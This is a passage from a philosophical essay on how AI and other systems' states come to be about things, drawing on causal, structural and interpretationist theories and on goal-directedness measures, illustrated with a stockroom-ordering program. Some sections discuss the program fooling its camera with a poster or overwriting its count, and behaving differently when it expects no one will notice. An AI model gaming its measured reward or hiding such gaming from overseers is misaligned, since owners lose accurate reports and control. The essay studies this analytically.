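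Chatbots that have had such training are therefore Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case. More tentatively, they include some models that learn only by prediction, in narrow domains such as the legal moves of a board game, where tracking the board helps predict the next move. In the 2023 version they also argued that a model can briefly gain such a function from examples in its prompt, for instance when it learns to turn colour names into numerical codes. They don't claim that any of these models understands language or has a mind.

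The workers' rankings raise the same problem as Demski's labelled examples. If a worker believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "what the worker will accept" fits the rewards better than "what is true". Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about indeterminate content misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That seems reasonable if we want to explain why a model is usually right about capitals, but less so if we want to know whether its function is to track what is true or what the worker will accept, because the answer "Sydney" is an error only in the first case.

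### Whose function it is

Cojocariu (2023) makes a more sweeping objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which appeared in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023. He accepts that training is a real kind of selection, but argues that it corrects only a language model's text, whereas the world itself corrects a frog with a bad detector, because the frog goes hungry. The workers who judge the model's text draw on their own contact with the world, but the model receives only a number. He concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the workers.

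Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop firing when it goes away. Real fires are among the distant causes of a language model's states, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire affects those states now. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their own words slowly change to suit the place, but the model keeps advising them to step outside for fresh air.

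The Mars example shows that the model's information is out of date, but not that its words no longer refer to anything. A friend on Earth who had never thought about Mars might write the same advice in a letter. The advice would be bad because "outside" referred to a place without breathable air, so the example works only if the words are about something. The difference between ancestry and coupling still matters for goals, because a system that nothing outside it can correct has little chance of achieving a goal.

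The stockroom program is coupled to its shelf, so its count falls when someone takes a box from the front. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots with the same advantage, such as those that run Google's Gemini Robotics models, which are trained on movements as well as images and language. Some of the robots' internal states survive training because they help produce actions that change the world in a certain way.

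But the point about borrowing still applies to the stockroom program, which isn't harmed when the shelf is empty, though its owner loses sales. In a comment on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak makes a related point about PID controllers, simple devices that keep a quantity such as temperature near a set value. Engineers also tune these to guide successful behaviour, and in both cases a person judges the success. Dretske thought something similar about thermostats. The metal strip in a thermostat switches the heating on because it indicates the temperature, but its function comes from the engineer who connected it for that reason.

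A trained program falls between the thermostat and the rat. Training kept its variables because of their effects, much as learning recruits a state in the rat's brain, and nobody decided what each variable should do. A person did choose the program's reward, though, and that reward does not benefit the program. The psychologist also chose the rat's reward, but it was food, which the rat wanted.

How much this matters depends on whether we are asking about reference or ownership. A selected-effects function requires only that something persists because of its effects, not that it benefits from them. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs for the sake of a person who can't see them, and what it has learned is still about kerbs. So the program's count can be about the boxes even though it is the owner who cares about them. That is a better reason to doubt that the goal of a full shelf is the program's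 own, because nothing goes well or badly for the program when the shelf is full or empty. Cojocariu would reject this division, since he thinks a living creature's concerns are part of what connects it to the world. But if reference required such concerns, the count couldn't be wrong about the boxes even after a theft, which is hard to accept.

### More than a single link

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, instead criticises both sides for treating reference as a single link between a word and a thing, a view he calls referential atomism. We judge that somebody is talking about Paris by noticing that they distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, draw sensible conclusions and keep to the subject, since we can't inspect a link in their mind. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. A causal chain from the city to a word may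 explain how the word got its reference, but not how a speaker or a model selects the right part of the profile in a given context.

Rhee thinks that human writing contains traces of these profiles, and that training can turn the traces into stable numerical patterns. Any reference a language model has is then derivative and comes through language, since the model's patterns originate in what people have done with words. Such reference would not exist only in a reader's interpretation, but Rhee denies that models refer in the way that people do.

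The stockroom program could have a modest profile. It might distinguish full boxes from cartons, accept a clerk's recount, and recognise the same shelf after somebody repaints it. Such a program would be harder to fool than one with a single number, and an inspector could test for these abilities without knowing how the owner trained it. But the identical programs in Leeds and York would have identical profiles, so something else, such as a causal connection, must determine which shelf each count is about.

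## The view that a model is about what shares its structure

On the structural view, a model is about what shares its structure. The lines on a street map of Leeds cross in the same order as the streets, so a visitor can plan a walk on the map and then take it, even though the map looks nothing like the city. Similarly, the stockroom program's model is about the stockroom because relations among the parts of the model match relations among the shelves. The program keeps the shelves full because of this match.

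The view goes back to Craik's idea of working models. He describes a "small-scale model" of the world and of the organism's own possible actions, in a passage that Brinck and Gärdenfors quote in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* (1999). Robert Cummins made shared structure the basis of content in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add in *Structural representations* (2017) that the shared structure must help the agent succeed.

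This view suits goals well because, unlike the causal view, it needs no extra step to explain what the program's target is about. A model can include a full shelf that doesn't exist yet, just as someone can trace next summer's trip on a map.

### Three shelves and three numbers

Suppose the stockroom now has a shelf of tea that will run out in two days, a shelf of rice that will last five, and a shelf of soap that will last nine. The program stores 1 for tea, 2 for rice and 3 for soap, and orders first for the shelf with the lowest number. Call this pairing of shelves with numbers $h$. It preserves the order of depletion:

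$$\text{if } x \text{ runs out before } y, \text{ then } h(x) < h(y).$$

A mapping that preserves relations in this way is a homomorphism. Of the six ways to pair three shelves with three numbers, only this one preserves the order. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use a looser definition that lets the match cover only some of the objects and relations.

A model that makes predictions also has to match how things change. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the standard condition for two machines:

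$$h_1[\delta(s, i)] = \delta'[h_1(s), h_2(i)].$$

Here $s$ is the arrangement of boxes on a shelf, $i$ is an event such as a sale, and $\delta$ gives the arrangement after the event. The functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ translate arrangements and events into the program's terms, and $\delta'$ is the program's arithmetic. If a clerk sells a box and then counts the shelf, the result is the same as counting first and subtracting one. Many arrangements of 40 boxes share the count of 40, so the mapping loses detail, which a homomorphism allows but an isomorphism does not. The equation fails after an unseen theft, because the shelf changes but the program doesn't subtract one.

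### Why the match has to matter

Many things share a structure without one representing the other. Three coffee cups of different sizes on the owner's desk also match the order in which the shelves run out, but nobody thinks they represent the shelves. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore count a match as representation only if changing how close the match is would change how well the agent does.

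For example, suppose a fault swaps the numbers for tea and rice, so the program orders rice first and the tea runs out. The numbers determine which order goes out first, but whether that order succeeds also depends on the shelves. A critic could object that the swapped numbers caused the shortage by themselves, so there is no need to mention a match. But the same swap would have done no harm if customers had also started buying rice at the rate they used to buy tea, and tea at the rate they used to buy rice.

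Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take an example from biology, the rat's hippocampus, a brain region where certain cells fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for places that are close together tend to fire together, so the pattern of firing mirrors the layout of the places. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experimenter distorting this pattern after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat's success depends on the match between the pattern and the maze, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. But they don't think a closer match is always better, since a model that included every dent in every box would be slow and would fit accidents of the past.

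The philosopher Alex Morgan objects that this makes structural representations no different from detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room warms, so its possible shapes also mirror the possible temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that an engineer could change which shape goes with which temperature, and the thermostat would still work if each shape set off the right response. The stockroom program compares its numbers with each other, so reassigning them in the same way would ruin its orders. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also think that a structural model partly controls behaviour from within. For example, someone who follows satellite navigation depends on what the device has stored, rather than reacting to landmarks in the city such as a church.

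Artiga (2026) explains that philosophers want this distinction because critics complain that theories of representation count too many things as representations, including simple detectors. But one can value structure and still accept that other representations are genuine. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, Miłkowski argues that his co-author shouldn't claim that only structural representations are genuine. The stockroom program needs both kinds of state, because its simulation of the shelves would soon become inaccurate if no camera corrected it.

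### What the good regulator theorem proves

If every successful controller had to contain a model of what it controls, we could infer that the program has a model of its shelves from the fact that it keeps them full. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper states this result, but their theorem is much weaker.

They consider a system in a random state $S$ and a regulator that makes a response $R$. Together these determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$. A regulator's behaviour consists of the probability of each response in each state, $P(R \mid S)$. It is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by the entropy

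$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z),$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Now suppose the regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, and the different responses lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without making the regulator worse. Its response is then a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$, which is all the theorem establishes.

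If 0, 12 or 60 boxes are missing each evening and the program orders exactly that many, its order is a function of the number missing. But a program that also tossed a coin to choose between two suppliers would do just as well, and its choice of supplier wouldn't be a function of that number. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex.

The function can also be constant, as the blog post *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out. Suppose a chute above the shelf always fills it to exactly 100 boxes. A program that opens the chute every evening, without checking anything, is optimal. Its response is the same in every state, so it's hard to see how it could be a model of the shelf. The measure of success also doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces. If a program left exactly 88 boxes every night, the entropy of the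 outcome would still be zero.

The theorem covers only the regulator's behavior, not its internal structure. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that a system could scramble everything on the way in, unscramble it on the way out, and still behave optimally.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result by changing what counts as having a model. An observer first picks a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state, and then a smaller set $K$ within it that the pair never leaves once it is inside. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany $x$:

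$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in K \,\}.$$

This $\psi$ is unrelated to the earlier one. These beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and receives inputs. But the result also covers a doorstop, whose single belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. So the program's success doesn't guarantee that it has any structure matching its shelves, and a supporter of the structural view has to look inside the program to find out whether it does.

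### Any three things will do

Suppose someone looks for the three numbers and finds them. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know little more about the physical world than its structure, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His objection applies equally to the program.

Suppose the owner has a mop, a kettle and an umbrella at home. We can pair the mop with 1, the kettle with 2 and the umbrella with 3, then define a relation $Q$ by listing its pairs: mop and kettle, mop and umbrella, kettle and umbrella. Ordered by $Q$, these things match the program's numbers exactly as well as the three shelves do.

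The recipe is general. Let $M$ be the set of items in a model and $S$ a relation on them. Given at least as many things outside, choose any one-to-one pairing $f$ and let

$$Q = \{\,(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) \in S\,\}.$$

Then $Q$ has the same structure as $S$. So if we claim only that *some* relation among outside things matches the model, our claim is true if there are enough things, and we learn little more from it than how many there are. There are $2^9 = 512$ two-place relations on any three objects, and six of them have the structure of the program's numbers. On the shelves, "runs out before" is one of those six relations.

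The view also makes error hard to explain. After the theft in Leeds, the identical programs in Leeds and York both store a count of 40, but only York has 40 boxes. If a model is about whatever it matches best, the Leeds program's model is about the stockroom in York, and is accurate. Cummins avoided this by separating a representation's content from its target, the thing the system is using it to represent, and treating error as a mismatch between the two. That seems right, but then something other than structure has to determine the target.

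Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that even the truth of everything we say would not settle what our words refer to. When someone in Leeds says "this shelf holds 28 boxes", "this shelf" ordinarily refers to the Leeds shelf. We can reinterpret the sentence so that "this shelf" refers to the York shelf, and "holds 28 boxes" applies to the York shelf exactly when there are 28 boxes on the Leeds one. The sentence is still true in the same circumstances. We can do this for the whole language with any permutation $\pi$, a reshuffling of all objects. Each name for $a$ now refers to $\pi(a)$, and each predicate applies to $\pi(x)$ exactly when it used to apply to $x$. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although nearly every name may have changed its reference.

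### Natural relations

Both arguments use relations that nobody would ordinarily notice, such as a list of household objects. David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that reference favours the natural ones. In his view, mass and charge are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of perfectly natural ones. Lewis thought that naturalness constrains reference whether or not anyone has a theory about it, so the constraint isn't just another sentence that Putnam can reinterpret.

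This excludes $Q$ and the strange property that the York shelf has when there are 28 boxes in Leeds. But it doesn't determine which of two ordinary relations the model is about. Suppose the tea is nearest the door, then the rice, then the soap. "Closer to the door than" also matches the numbers, and is probably more natural than "runs out before", which involves customers and prices. The shelves in York may also run out in the same order.

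The requirement that success depend on the match deals with these cases better. If a clerk moves the soap next to the door, the program does as well as before. But if the owner halves the price of soap so that it runs out first, and the numbers stay the same, the soap shelf ends up empty. So the program's success depends on a match with the order in which goods run out. Changes to the mop, or to the shelves in York, don't affect the program's success in Leeds.

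However, this test needs a standard of success. It selects the shelves if success means full shelves, but whatever determines the log's entries if success means a log that reports full shelves. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take the standard from the function of the mechanism that contains the model, which is reasonable for a rat looking for food. But we can't apply the test to the program until we know whether its goal concerns the shelves or the log, which is what we wanted to find out. This is a good reason to use structure within a theory of functions, as Shea does, rather than as a replacement for one.

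### "You are here"

Maps in shopping centres have a dot marked "You are here". Without it, a visitor could learn that the bakery is two doors from the bank but not which way to walk.

Brinck and Gärdenfors's distinction between cued and detached representations explains what the dot adds. A cued representation stands for something present, as when a chicken sees a dark shape overhead and takes it for a hawk. A detached representation can occur without its object. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to look for a twig has a detached representation of a stick that may not exist yet. Brinck and Gärdenfors call all of an animal's detached representations together its inner world, where it can try out actions safely.

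But an agent with only detached representations couldn't act on its plans. In their example, someone who knows that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist at noon on the 1st of April will miss the appointment unless she knows that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st. Similarly, a rat has to represent its present location on its map before it can plan a route. Agents therefore also need indexical representations, which work like "here", "now" and "I". These depend on a spatial, temporal or causal connection to what they represent.

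Brinck and Gärdenfors offer this as a condition for acting, but it also helps answer Newman's objection. Suppose three display tables each touch the other two, and the program stores a plan of three points, each linked to the other two. There are six ways to pair the points with the tables, and all six match linked points to touching tables. If the camera connects one point to its table, only two ways remain, and a second connection leaves one. In the same way, the Leeds program's model is about Leeds because a camera in Leeds updates the model and the program sends its orders to an address in Leeds.

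The anchor is the camera's actual connection to the shelf, not a stored line that Putnam could reinterpret. Franklin made this reply in defense of causal theories. The structural view therefore relies on causes for its anchors, so it shares the causal view's problem of choosing between near and far causes.

Shared structure still lets a model represent things that causal links alone would not. Suppose the program's floor plan includes a storeroom behind the shop, and no signal from that room has ever reached the program. If the camera links two or three points on the plan to places in the shop, the plan can represent the storeroom by its position relative to those places. The program could then have the goal of filling a shelf in the storeroom, even if nobody has built the shelf yet.

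### Models as tools for inference

Trying to pin down reference may be misplaced. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that a model represents something if it allows its user to draw useful inferences about it. Scientific models leave out a great deal and often include things that aren't there, like the smooth curves for numbers of predators and prey in the Volterra–Lotka equations. Biologists still learn from these equations, and making them more accurate might make them harder to understand. On this view, almost anything can represent anything, as long as it is adequate for some purpose its user has.

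Newman's objection has much less force here, because this account requires more than a match in structure. Even if the program's numbers match the structure of a mop, nobody uses them to draw conclusions about the mop. The account also fits how the program uses its model, since the program orders tea when tea has the lowest number.

But this helps only if the inferences are *about* tea, and the program would place the same order whether its inferences were about the tea shelf or about a picture of it. This would probably not trouble Pesonen, who thinks that psychology can explain thinking without determinate reference, and that if anything fixes reference, it isn't internal mental states. That may be a sensible policy for psychologists, but it is less helpful to an owner who wants to know whether the program would hang a poster in front of its camera, because that depends on whether the program's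 goal is about the shelf or the picture.

### When two models must share a variable

The owner might settle for knowing whether the program's model contains the variable the owner thinks of as the number of boxes. But two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures. This problem is associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one model's hidden variable can still be recovered from the other's.

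Suppose two programs predict the same camera pictures, $X_1$, and the same readings from a scale under the shelf, $X_2$. They agree on which observation is which. The first has a hidden variable $\Lambda$, the number of boxes, and the second has some other hidden variable, perhaps a list of 500 numbers. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each variable explains the whole connection between the two observations, a condition they call mediation:

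$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Once we know how many boxes there are, for instance, the picture tells us nothing more about the scale. The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each observation alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant portions are nearly independent.

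If the number of boxes is a natural latent, it must be a function of whatever hidden variable the second program uses. The picture and the scale each reveal the number, and that variable accounts for everything the two share, so the number must be recoverable from it. The guarantee fails without this redundancy, because the second program could use the picture itself as its hidden variable. The number would then have to be computable from the picture alone, and by the same reasoning from the scale alone.

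The theorem tolerates small errors. In the earlier example, there is a 1% chance of an unseen theft of 12 boxes, which the scale would register. Someone who knew the picture would therefore be uncertain about the number of boxes by about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell's bound implies that someone who knew the second program's variable would be uncertain about the number by at most twice that.

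In the AXRP interview, Wentworth proposes the broader hypothesis that many kinds of mind will converge on much the same abstractions, including most human concepts. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks contain such variables. If they do, the owner could look in an unfamiliar program for a variable that represents the number of boxes, with some confidence that it exists.

That would show that two models agree, but not what either is about. Both conditions concern only the probabilities of observations, and these can be identical in Leeds, York and a computer that generates false pictures and scale readings. The theorem also treats variables as equivalent if each can be calculated from the other. As long as every box weighs 12 kg, "100 boxes" and "1,200 kg on the shelf" are interchangeable. If the supplier switches to boxes of 6 kg, a program with the first goal stops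 ordering at 100 boxes, while a program with the second continues to 200.

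## The view that aboutness depends on the best interpretation of behaviour

An owner who can't find a variable for boxes inside the program could still ask which description best predicts its behaviour. Suppose somebody treats the program as wanting 100 boxes and believing what it should have learned from the camera and the delivery notes. When the program has seen 40 boxes, this person expects it to order 60, and is right nearly every day without having read any code. On the interpretationist view, having the goal of 100 boxes just means that this description predicts the program's behaviour reliably and better than rival descriptions do.

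In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a genuine believer.

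Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs to a system is to include every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. After the unseen theft, the 12 missing boxes matter to the program, but its experience hasn't revealed that they are gone. The interpreter therefore attributes to it the false belief that there are 40 boxes on the shelf. Dennett thinks false beliefs always need a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. Here the explanation starts from the program's true beliefs that the picture hasn't changed and that no clerk has logged a box out.

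One objection is that this view would give goals to anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the desire adds nothing to our predictions. A thermostat is a harder case. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that we can replace its supposed goal of 68 degrees with the single physical rule that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A program that only subtracts its count from 100 and orders the difference is much like the thermostat. But we would need a long list of rules to describe a program that could also fetch boxes from a storeroom, try a second supplier or ask a clerk to look behind a pillar, and "it wants 100 boxes" would cover them all.

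### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's best-known example is the "two-bitser", a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters ("two bits" is slang for 25 cents). When it accepts a coin, it goes into a physical state that he calls Q. Some worthless slugs also put it into Q. We count these responses as mistakes only because the people who built and use the machine wanted it to detect only quarters.

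Now somebody installs the device in Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 came from the same metal stock as American quarters. A standard machine can't tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian company chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now indicates a quarter-balboa and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the device arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett says its first Q there means nothing until somebody puts the device to use.

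Many philosophers would accept this for a drinks machine but not for people. Fodor, Searle and Dretske, as Dennett reads them, hold that there is a further fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. Dennett replies with a story about someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to protect them. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots, and it may develop projects its owner would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived aboutness because it exists to preserve its owner, then our states do too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

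He also concludes from this that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is correct, because natural selection has no thoughts that we could consult. This step is less convincing, since someone could accept that our aboutness comes from natural selection and still think, as Millikan does, that the history of selection determines what our thoughts are about.

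### Solving for belief and desire together

Suppose a clerk who speaks an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever a delivery arrives. We could work out what the sentence meant if we knew what she believed at those moments, or work out what she believed if we knew what it meant, but we know neither. Donald Davidson called this situation radical interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his remark that an interpreter must somehow deliver a theory of belief and a theory of meaning "simultaneously". Davidson started from a principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to treat most of the speaker's beliefs as true and consistent.

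David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) begins with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks what they imply about his beliefs, desires and language. Two of Lewis's constraints apply even to a program that doesn't speak:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe given his evidence, and wants what it would make sense for someone with his history to want.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

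Rationalization alone would allow the stockroom program to want an *empty* shelf, if it believed that orders make boxes disappear. Charity excludes this, because every delivery in its records is evidence against that belief. But both constraints still allow the program to want a picture of a full shelf and to believe, correctly, that ordering boxes will produce one.

In later essays, Davidson gave a reason to prefer the boxes. Quine had tied the meaning of simple sentences to the stimulation of nerve endings. Davidson tied it instead to the nearest cause that the speaker's and the interpreter's responses share. A clerk and the program both react when a box arrives, but the clerk's eyes and the program's camera have no signal in common, so the nearest cause they share is the box. Davidson called this approach triangulation, and it works well for a program that a clerk regularly corrects. He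 thought only creatures with a language have beliefs, so he would not have credited the stockroom program with any.

### Deciding between a high reading and boxes

To find out whether the program wants a high camera reading or boxes on the shelf, the interpreter needs situations in which the two goals lead to different acts, such as one where the program is offered a cheap poster of a full shelf. The table lists others.

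| Situation | If it wants a high reading | If it wants boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reports that 12 boxes are missing from the back, where the camera can't see | Orders nothing extra | Orders 12 more |
| The owner offers a scale for the shelf at a small price | Declines | Pays, if thefts are common enough |
| The camera will be off for a week | Waits until it is back on | Keeps ordering |
| Part of the shelf is out of the camera's view | Leaves that part empty | Fills it |

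No single result is decisive, because the interpreter is attributing beliefs as well as goals. A program that ignores the poster might want a high reading but believe that the poster will fall. The interpreter can check this if the program can report its predictions. If it predicts a picture of a full shelf and still orders boxes, a belief that the poster will fall doesn't explain the orders.

A supporter of this interpretation might then suggest that the program expects its owner to switch it off for cheating. This is harder to dismiss, because the expectation may well be true and the principle of charity favours attributing true beliefs. To test this, the interpreter would need a case in which the program has good reason to think that nobody will find out. Experiments that separate readings from objects are designed to create such cases.

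If none of these situations ever arises, the two interpretations predict the same orders all year. There may still be an answer, since what the program *would* do with a poster also counts, and the code might show this. But a very simple program might have no way of responding to posters, scales or clerks' reports. In that case, interpretationists would say there is nothing left to discover. The owner can say that the program wants boxes, but it would be just as accurate to say that it wants a high reading.

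Dennett describes how this indeterminacy shrinks. A thermostat connected to different equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is generous to say that it has beliefs about heat. If we give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some facts about geography, and the job of buying fuel, there are far fewer other jobs it could do without changes to its internal organisation. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle.

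Even then, the best interpretation doesn't determine which particular thing a state is about. Dennett says the thermostat's belief is about this boiler because the thermostat is fastened to it. So interpretation alone can't distinguish the identical programs in Leeds and York either, and an interpreter has to rely on the causal connection between each program and its shelf.

### Better for whom?

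June Ku, who has written a formal theory of how a brain's states get their meaning, suggested in a 2021 discussion that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On Ku's view, a system refers to something outside itself when we explain its workings and behaviour better by giving its states the content "the cause of this and that sensory state" than the content "this sensory state". One way to meet this condition would be to reason by the rules of Judea Pearl's causal models, which distinguish the effects of an action from mere correlations. Ku applies this view to desires as well as beliefs.

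A program that just compares a number with 100 would then have a goal about its reading, while one that predicts that a poster would change the picture but not the shelf begins to qualify as having a goal about boxes. The description "the cause of this picture and that weight" picks out the boxes rather than the light, because light affects the picture but not the reading from a scale under the shelf, and boxes affect both. The word "this" also ties the content to one particular camera, which would distinguish Leeds from York.

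Charlie Steiner, who took the other side in the discussion of Ku's talk, pointed out that nobody can say what a thermostat's real-world goal is without knowing whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Steiner agreed with Ku's idea about better explanations but asked who the explanations were better for. A being with perfect knowledge of physics and of someone's brain could predict that person's every movement without mentioning wants or beliefs. Steiner would want to tell it to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality."

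Dennett accepted part of this in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. But in *True Believers* he argues that even super-physicists would miss something objective. He imagines Martians who can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares. They miss a real pattern if they don't see that thousands of other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Likewise, the program could send its order by email, by phone or through a clerk, and 60 boxes would arrive in each case.

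This answers the worry that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. It doesn't fully answer Steiner, because observers can disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. Dennett accepts that two interpretations could be about equally good, and says that this would itself be an objective fact. The choice matters a great deal for Ku, because *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* proposes to combine different people's goals, and it compares them by first translating each person's concepts into the things in the world they refer to. If two standards of explanation gave different referents, they could give different combined goals.

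### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have formalised the intentional stance mathematically. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg, uses Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that a system pursues some goal with the hypothesis that it just maps inputs to outputs. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

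If the supplier halves each delivery, an order for 60 boxes brings only 30. A program that adapts by ordering 120 is an agent by this definition. To find out what it values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues would take each thing it might value and cut that thing's effects on everything else. For example, the owner could freeze the camera's picture and then halve the deliveries. A program that wants boxes will still double its orders, as long as it learns of both changes or is retrained under the new conditions, while one that wants a high reading will no longer have a reason to care how many boxes arrive.

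In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single choice among $n$ actions, their measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{1/n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

Here $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the proposed goal, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the system picks better actions. The measure is how much better, in bits, someone can predict the system's actions by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

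We can apply this to the earlier choice between ordering boxes, hanging the picture and overwriting the count. These actions score 5, 9 and −1 if the goal is a high reading, and 5, −1 and −1 if the goal is boxes. If the program always orders, the goal of boxes gets the highest possible result, $\log_2 3$ or about 1.58 bits, while the goal of a high reading gets about 0.02. But if the program can only order or wait, both goals predict that it will order, and both get exactly 1 bit.

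The measure therefore gives a tie in exactly the cases where interpreters disagree. It also depends on the list of goals and actions that the investigator supplies. If the investigator leaves "the clerk labels the shelf full" off the list, the measure can't show that the program has that goal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested each model on parts of a task, then compared its result on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most of the models fell short, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. This is a useful measure of effort, but it assumes the model has the goal it was given, so it doesn't determine whether a model wants boxes or readings.

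### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks content depends even more on the interpreter. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that a theory of how a brain or program works should describe the causes of its behaviour as a computation, such as adding numbers or smoothing an image. The theory should also describe the system's usual surroundings, including what normally correlates with each internal state. In her view, these two descriptions together explain why the system succeeds. When scientists say that a state represents an edge or a fly, they are adding a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose.

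Egan thinks that we can choose between Millikan's and Neander's accounts of the frog's signal according to what we want to explain. "Food" suits someone explaining how the signal helps the frog survive, and "small, dark, moving thing" suits someone explaining the mechanism. Because a state is right or wrong only under a gloss, whether the frog is mistaken about a pellet also depends on the gloss. Similarly, the shop's owner would say that the count was wrong by 12 after the theft, while an engineer testing the camera would say that it was correct.

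Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, describes the gloss in Egan's account as a way of marketing one's research, and sees the account as a challenge to anyone who thinks that content is more than a product of our interpretations. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that uncertainty about what the toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests, because how and where the mechanism works makes some contents much more plausible than others. Orlandi also asks why saying that someone believes it is raining picks out the state that makes them fetch an umbrella rather than one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist can answer that the state really represents rain.

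Egan has a partial answer, since on her account the state normally correlates with rain, and this correlation is a fact about the world. But her view is a little unsatisfying for the stockroom, where the count correlates with both boxes and pictures. The owner may want to know whether the program will hang a poster, and calling its goal "boxes" won't stop it from hanging one. Egan would presumably say that the owner should look at the computation, which determines what the program does. That seems right, but then one gloss will predict the program's choices about posters better than the other, which gives the owner a reason beyond convenience to prefer it.

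### Prediction without inner goals

Realists about goals object that successful prediction shows only that a system behaves as if it had a goal. For example, Dennett's electrician explained that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse path. This advice helped Dennett protect his water pump, but hardly anyone would conclude that lightning has goals. Realists say that to have a goal, a system needs an inner state that represents the outcome and guides its actions.

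A lookup table makes the objection stronger. In a 1981 paper, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by finding each reply in an enormous list. A similar list could replace the stockroom program, giving the right order for every possible sequence of daily counts. We could predict its orders perfectly by taking the intentional stance, even though nothing in the machine works out what an order would do.

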